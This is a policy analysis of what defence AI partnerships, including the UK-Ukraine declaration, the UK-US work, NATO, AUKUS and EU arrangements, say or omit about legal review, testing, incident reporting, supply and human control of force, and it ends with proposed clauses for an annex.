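For five years the figure is about 0.87, which few governments at war could manage. Cheating on software is easy to hide because a drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that doesn't. Captured weapons offer some evidence, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but only after an attack. A more careful opponent would also encrypt the software.

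## What defence agreements say about risk, and what they leave out

Allies can check on each other more easily than rivals can, because they already share data, train together and sometimes run the same software. They could therefore agree on safeguards that the United States and China would not accept. But the AI agreements defence partners have made since 2020 are mostly about developing and deploying systems faster, and many of their terms are not public.

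### Eight safeguards to look for

The eight safeguards in this table come from laws, policies and advice that already exist, so partners could copy much of the wording.

| Safeguard | What an agreement could require | Where the expectation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Each side reviews a shared system and tells the other the result | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, for the states it binds |
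| Risk assessment before use | A written assessment before a system leaves a trial | REAIM's 2026 text |
| Joint testing | Agreed measures, and results that both sides can see | NATO's 2024 AI strategy |
| Human role in the use of force | A list of the decisions that a person must make | British, American and NATO policy, each in different words |
| Incident reporting | A deadline for telling the partner about a serious failure | REAIM's 2026 text, which sets no deadline |
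| Data security | Rules on who may hold data and how to detect tampering | The 2025 guidance from four Five Eyes countries |
| Crisis communication | A contact for warning other states about an accident | REAIM's 2026 text and the US-China incident channel |
| Continuity of supply | Notice before a partner withdraws data, software or support | NATO's 2024 AI strategy and advice to military buyers |

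Crisis communication belongs in defence agreements, even between friendly countries. If two countries build a system together and it hits the wrong target in a third, they need to decide who explains the mistake, and to whom.

### The UK-Ukraine declaration

President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed their AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is only about 500 words long, and its last sentence makes clear that the "deal" in the press release is a political promise with no legally binding obligations. Britain normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but a declaration of this kind does not require this.

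The two leaders divided the work into three pillars. In the first, the governments develop models together, set up secure ways to share data and computing power, and carry out "joint assurance". In the second, companies develop and test AI for military problems the governments have agreed on. In the third, universities and other researchers study autonomy, AI assurance, cyber security and synthetic data (artificial examples that stand in for real ones).

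#### What "joint assurance" could mean

The declaration does not define "joint assurance", which could mean at least three things. Suppose the partners build a model that finds armoured vehicles, and Ukrainian engineers retrain it every week.

- Both countries test each version before either uses it. If a British test took two months, Ukraine would have replaced the model eight times before it ended.
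- Each country accepts the other's results. Britain could then use the model quickly, but on the strength of tests against Russian vehicles in Ukraine.
- The countries agree on how to count errors and exchange their results, but each approves the model for its own uses.

The third version seems the most practical, because it lets Ukraine keep its pace and gives Britain evidence it can compare with its own. It would also show quickly whether the model does worse on British ground. The declaration would allow any of the three, or something weaker, such as an annual meeting of test engineers.

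#### What the safeguards protect

The safeguards the declaration does name cover data, intellectual property and export controls, "in line with the national legislation". The partners also promise to respect each other's sovereignty over assets and data. They will share results with other allies only by mutual agreement, which in effect gives each partner a veto.

These promises protect what the partners own. Ukraine has good reason to insist on them, because its soldiers collected the footage at great risk and Russia would like to know what the cameras can see. But the wording doesn't settle who controls a model that both countries trained. If Ukraine later withdrew some of its images, Britain could delete the files, but the model would keep what it had learned from them. Reliably removing what it had learned means retraining the model without the images, which could take weeks and make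 the model worse.

#### What is missing

The declaration's only general reference to responsible use is in the preamble, where the leaders mention the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive application of Defence AI". It does not mention human control over the use of force, legal reviews, accidents or escalation.

The human role matters here because the partnership covers more than guarding bases with fibre-optic cables. Its second pilot project explores low-power AI chips for future drones, robots and autonomous systems, according to the UK government. These chips would let a small drone run better recognition software without a radio link, which could help it choose its own targets.

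The declaration also does not oblige Ukraine to tell Britain about accidents. If a model trained by a British university steered a Ukrainian drone into an apartment building, Britain would want to know quickly, because its own drones might have the same fault and its ministers would face questions about the accident.

Russia might also see British involvement as a hostile act. In September 2024 President Putin said that if Western countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, they would be at war with Russia. They allowed this two months later and no war with Russia followed, which suggests the threat was partly a bluff. But Britain's role is harder to establish with software than with a missile, because investigators can trace a fragment to a British factory but may be unable to tell who trained a model. Moscow could therefore exaggerate Britain's role or miss it. Britain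 and Ukraine could prepare by agreeing in advance what to say publicly about that role.

#### The arrangements that were to follow

The leaders promised to bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months". By early December neither government appeared to have published any.

Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said in Washington on 15 October that Britain had access to Ukraine's Avengers platform and that universities, researchers and technology firms were using it to develop AI with Ukraine, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026). Some terms for using the data must already exist, because a university can't responsibly accept military footage without rules on who may see it and where to store it. Those rules may be in contracts with each user.

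Denmark and Ukraine made a similar arrangement more openly. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents* reports that the two countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent on AI, while Ukraine's defence ministry and the Danish Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Defence signed a separate agreement on access to Avengers. Britain's arrangements may also be split between two agreements, with the practical rules in the second.

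### The UK-US partnership

Four weeks after the Kyiv signing, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The UK government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* describes this as "the launch of work" on a partnership. The partnership is meant to help Britain protect critical infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space" and to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. The British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

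According to Stan's *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (2026), Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the two countries "are developing" the partnership but gave no further detail. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported the next day that the government had published no delivery timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. No agreement text appeared to be public by early December, and there may not be one yet, since officials had only started work in September.

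AI that guards infrastructure needs some of the same safeguards as AI that chooses targets, even though it sounds less risky. For example, a shared system might mark a cargo ship in the North Sea as a threat to an undersea cable, and a British patrol might board the ship and find only an engine fault. If an American office trained the model, it would need a report of the mistake to correct it, and the model's other users would need a warning. The shipowner's government might also want an explanation. Incident reporting would serve all of them, and the partners could agree on it without settling any questions about autonomous weapons.

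### NATO's principles, strategy and review board

NATO has published much more than Britain and the United States have about their partnership. Its members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021:

- Lawfulness covers national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law "as applicable", in the wording quoted by Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*.
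- Responsibility and accountability require a clear line to the people who answer for a system.
- Explainability and traceability mean that people can understand and review how a system works.
- Reliability means testing a system for a well-defined use throughout its life.
- Governability includes the ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off.
- Bias mitigation means taking steps against unintended bias in data and software.

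NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. At the time it released only an official summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary sets out plans for testing across the alliance, using test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's agency for working with start-ups. Allied facilities should be able to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the principles. The summary also mentions helping members to "safeguard access to vital components", a general promise about supply. It does not cover incident reporting or crisis channels.

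Each NATO member nominates one person to the Data and AI Review Board, which is meant to put the principles into practice. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles, and the board develops checklists, templates and a certification standard. All of this is voluntary for member countries, according to NATO's summary of the board's role. Because national armed forces own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, the board's strongest powers apply to only a small part of the alliance's military AI.

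Work on the certification standard began in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The board planned it as a process standard, which certifies that a team followed certain steps. A team could define its drone's use, record its data sources, run the tests and review the results, and still have a drone that misses one tank in five, so the certificate would help an ally only if it came with the test results.

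At their 2025 summit, NATO's members also agreed to integrate new technologies into their armed forces within 24 months. The plan encourages governments to improve their buying procedures, commit resources and "accept risk", according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026). That risk may be mainly financial. But the review board's founding text also forbids it to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, so a board member who wanted another month of testing would have to show that it was necessary.

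One useful part of the same plan is its common NATO standards for approving new products. At the Ankara summit in 2026, members announced a marketplace for counter-drone equipment in which every product will be "NATO-tested". If the alliance published the test conditions and error rates with that label, a small member could buy a system without repeating the tests.

### Three looser arrangements

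#### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon's AI office set up the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 with officials from 13 countries, and three more countries soon joined. The group includes several NATO members as well as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Defence ministries use it to compare their work on ethics, data and cooperation. It has no treaty or public charter.

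The forum's most useful product may be advice. In 2024 the Pentagon was building online guides to help officials develop AI responsibly, and planned versions for allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies* (2024). The responsible-AI office has since lost most of its staff, so it probably produces less of this advice now. Little about the forum's recent work is public.

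#### AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, Britain and the United States publicise their joint AI trials, but they do not appear to have published an agreement on how they develop, test and share the models. They have at least announced one for hypersonic missiles, another technology under Pillar II. They signed that arrangement in November 2024 and announced up to six joint flight-test campaigns by 2028, with a budget of $252 million. They may have a similar agreement for AI that they have not announced.

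The firmest AUKUS safeguards are in export law. The 2024 relaxation of export controls benefits only approved companies and institutions, and someone who passes controlled material to an unapproved firm can be prosecuted. No published AUKUS rule is as strict about errors that AI models learn, such as mistaking tractors for tanks.

#### The EU's partnerships

Since 2024 the European Union has signed security and defence partnerships with Norway, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada, among others. These political documents cover many subjects, from sanctions to cyber attacks, and generally treat AI as a matter for consultation. The EU could not promise much more about the use of force, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Its AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

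EU funding rules are more exact. In 2025 the EU created SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans. Normally, no more than 35% of the value of the components in a product bought with these loans may come from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries. For the more complex categories, which include AI, the contractor must also be able to change the design without restrictions imposed by other states. Signing a security and defence partnership is one of the conditions for a non-EU country to take part in joint purchases. A partnership may therefore contain little on supply, but it can help a country join a programme that has a strict rule against foreign control.

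### The agreements compared

In this comparison, a safeguard is "specified" if the public text names a procedure, a duty or a body to carry it out, and "general" if the text only mentions the subject. "Unknown" means no text is public, either because the partners keep it private or have not written one. The EU's partnerships are not in the table because their wording varies by partner.

| Safeguard | UK-Ukraine | UK-US | NATO | AI Partnership for Defense | AUKUS Pillar II |
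|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Absent | Unknown | General | Unknown | Unknown |
| Risk assessment before use | Absent | Unknown | General | Unknown | Unknown |
| Joint testing | General | Unknown | Specified | Unknown | General |
| Human role in the use of force | Absent | Unknown | General | Unknown | Unknown |
| Incident reporting | Absent | Unknown | Not in the summaries | Unknown | Unknown |
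| Data security | General | Unknown | General | Unknown | Specified, in export law |
| Crisis communication | Absent | Unknown | Not in the summaries | Unknown | Unknown |
| Continuity of supply | Absent | Unknown | General | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these marks are debatable. NATO has a procedure for self-assessment, but the assessments are periodic and concern the principles, so a project could start using a system before its first assessment. The table therefore lists risk assessment at NATO as general. It lists joint testing at NATO as specified because the strategy names the facilities and what they should determine, although no member has to use them.

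The UK-Ukraine column looks worse than NATO's partly because the declaration is public in full. NATO's strategy covers a whole alliance and took years to develop, while the declaration is a short statement of intent, so readers should expect less of it. The table also covers only what the documents say, and Britain may already tell Ukraine about every fault it finds, even if the declaration doesn't commit it to doing so.

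### Why the gaps exist

#### Secret or unpublished details

Partners have good reasons to keep some details private, such as the conditions in which a shared drone fails. Even publishing the names of the participating laboratories might attract spies. British researchers already have access to Ukrainian data, and Denmark has a separate agreement, which suggests that practical rules exist outside the public declarations.

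Secrecy is a weaker explanation for leaving out a whole subject. The partners could publicly promise to report serious incidents to each other without revealing anything about the incidents. The AUKUS countries published their 2024 agreement on naval nuclear propulsion, which is among their most secret technologies. It requires Australia to compensate Britain and the United States for losses from nuclear risks, and it lets any of the three leave with a year's notice. The three governments could publish similar clauses for AI without publishing any code.

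In the declaration, Britain and Ukraine promised further arrangements within months, which they would not have needed to do if they had already settled the details in a secret annex. At least some of the terms were therefore probably unwritten in August.

#### National rules

A second explanation is that each country's own rules apply anyway. Britain and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must review new weapons whatever their declaration contains. British forces also follow the defence ministry's policy on human involvement. It would be normal for a short declaration to leave out these duties, so this explanation works fairly well for legal review and the human role.

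In its defence AI strategy, the UK government wrote that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Head Office sets policy, while each part of the ministry pursues the kinds of AI most relevant to it. A Ukrainian official who wanted to know which British rule applied to a shared model might have to ask several offices.

National rules also cannot create duties between countries, such as a duty for Ukraine to report an accident or for Britain to keep supplying computing power. Incident reporting, joint testing and continuity of supply need an agreement, and the UK-Ukraine declaration covers only one of the three, in a two-word mention.

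Allies have filled this kind of gap before. Each air force had its own accident rules, but those did not settle who should investigate when a Dutch pilot crashed in Germany. NATO's STANAG 3531 is a standard for investigating and reporting accidents with military aircraft, missiles and drones that involve more than one member.

#### Speed

The public texts give the most direct evidence for speed. Zelensky and Burnham chose a "pilot-first" approach and wanted their partnership to move at the pace their security requires. The British half of the UK-US work is a taskforce with £100 million, according to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces, and the government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says its leaders have "the authority to move quickly".

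In his October speech Streeting set a target of two years from concept to contract for new platforms, compared with six now. His example was RAVEN, a missile launcher that industry designed and delivered in four months from a two-sentence requirement. So short a requirement may have been enough because engineers know what a launcher has to do. Two sentences could hardly cover an image classifier's error rates and the light, weather and terrain it needs to handle.

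Governments also announce partnerships before they have decided what is in them, so the texts written for these announcements are naturally short. Britain and Germany plan to test, develop and eventually field military AI together, but their officials will not meet until spring 2027 to decide how, and nobody has announced any systems, programmes or budget (Calea Europeană, *Marea Britanie și Germania intenționează să dezvolte împreună sisteme bazate pe inteligență*, citing a newspaper article by Streeting).

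Ukraine has a very strong case for speed because it is fighting for survival, and a better model next week may save more people than a perfectly tested one next year. War on the Rocks acknowledges that guardrails may put an armed force at a disadvantage against an enemy that has none. It still argues that Britain should invest in mandatory testing and transparency, and warns that rapid investment could otherwise undermine the security it is supposed to bring. Britain has more time for this than Ukraine because it is not under attack.

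But haste does not explain why the leaders left out incident reporting. They mentioned intellectual property, export controls and NATO interoperability, and adding a line on it would not have delayed them.

#### Disagreement

Disagreement is a plausible reason for silence between London and Washington. Hours before Burnham's speech at the UN, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI. Britain endorsed the 2026 REAIM text and the United States did not, and the two countries use different phrases for the human role. Writing a shared sentence on that role might require their officials to settle a question that both governments are still reviewing. No text is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they tried.

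Disagreement among NATO members can produce general language. They have many different views on a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Turkey does not want a binding instrument. All 32 can agree to a phrase such as "appropriate levels of judgment" because each can interpret it in its own way.

This explanation is weak for Britain and Ukraine. Both endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, so they had accepted wording on legal reviews, risk assessment and incident reporting that they could have reused. They may still disagree about how much autonomy to give a drone when it is being jammed, but that would explain only one of the gaps.

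#### Which explanation fits

Speed best explains why the texts are so short, and different national policies may explain the silence on the human role, but neither explains why the agreements have a clause on property and none on accidents. A simpler explanation may be that the officials who negotiate technology partnerships want access to data, contracts and equipment, and they protect these because a leak or a legal dispute would end the cooperation. Other officials deal with arms control and accidents.

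Britain's work with Canada gives this idea some support. In October 2026 the two governments renewed a partnership on AI security. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they listed common standards, regular exchanges on the risks of advanced AI and on evaluation methods, possible staff exchanges, and coordinated tests. The same British government had signed the declaration with Ukraine less than two months earlier. The comparison is imperfect, because Canada is not at war and the partnership does not cover weapons. But it shows that British officials can write such clauses quickly when the purpose of the meeting is safety.

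### What a short annex could add

Britain and Ukraine could still put the missing safeguards into the arrangements they have promised. Four clauses would cover most of them:

- Each government tells the other within 72 hours of learning that a shared model contributed to a strike on the wrong target, or acted outside its authority.
- Whoever passes on a model also passes on its test results, with the version, the conditions and the number of trials.
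- Each government gives 90 days' notice before it withdraws data or computing power, and the other may keep using models that it has already trained.
- Each government states which decisions to use force a person must make when its forces use a shared model.

The first clause would be risky for Ukraine, because a list of its failures would be valuable to Russia. A classified channel between the two ministries would reduce that risk.

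The second clause adds almost no burden for a careful developer. Ukraine would find the third hard to accept without exceptions for cases such as discovering that a British user had leaked its footage.

The fourth clause is the hardest, because Ukraine gives its drones more freedom to select targets than Britain's published policy seems to allow. The two governments don't need identical rules to work together. If each wrote its own rule into the annex, British researchers would at least know how Ukrainian forces are allowed to use the models they help build.
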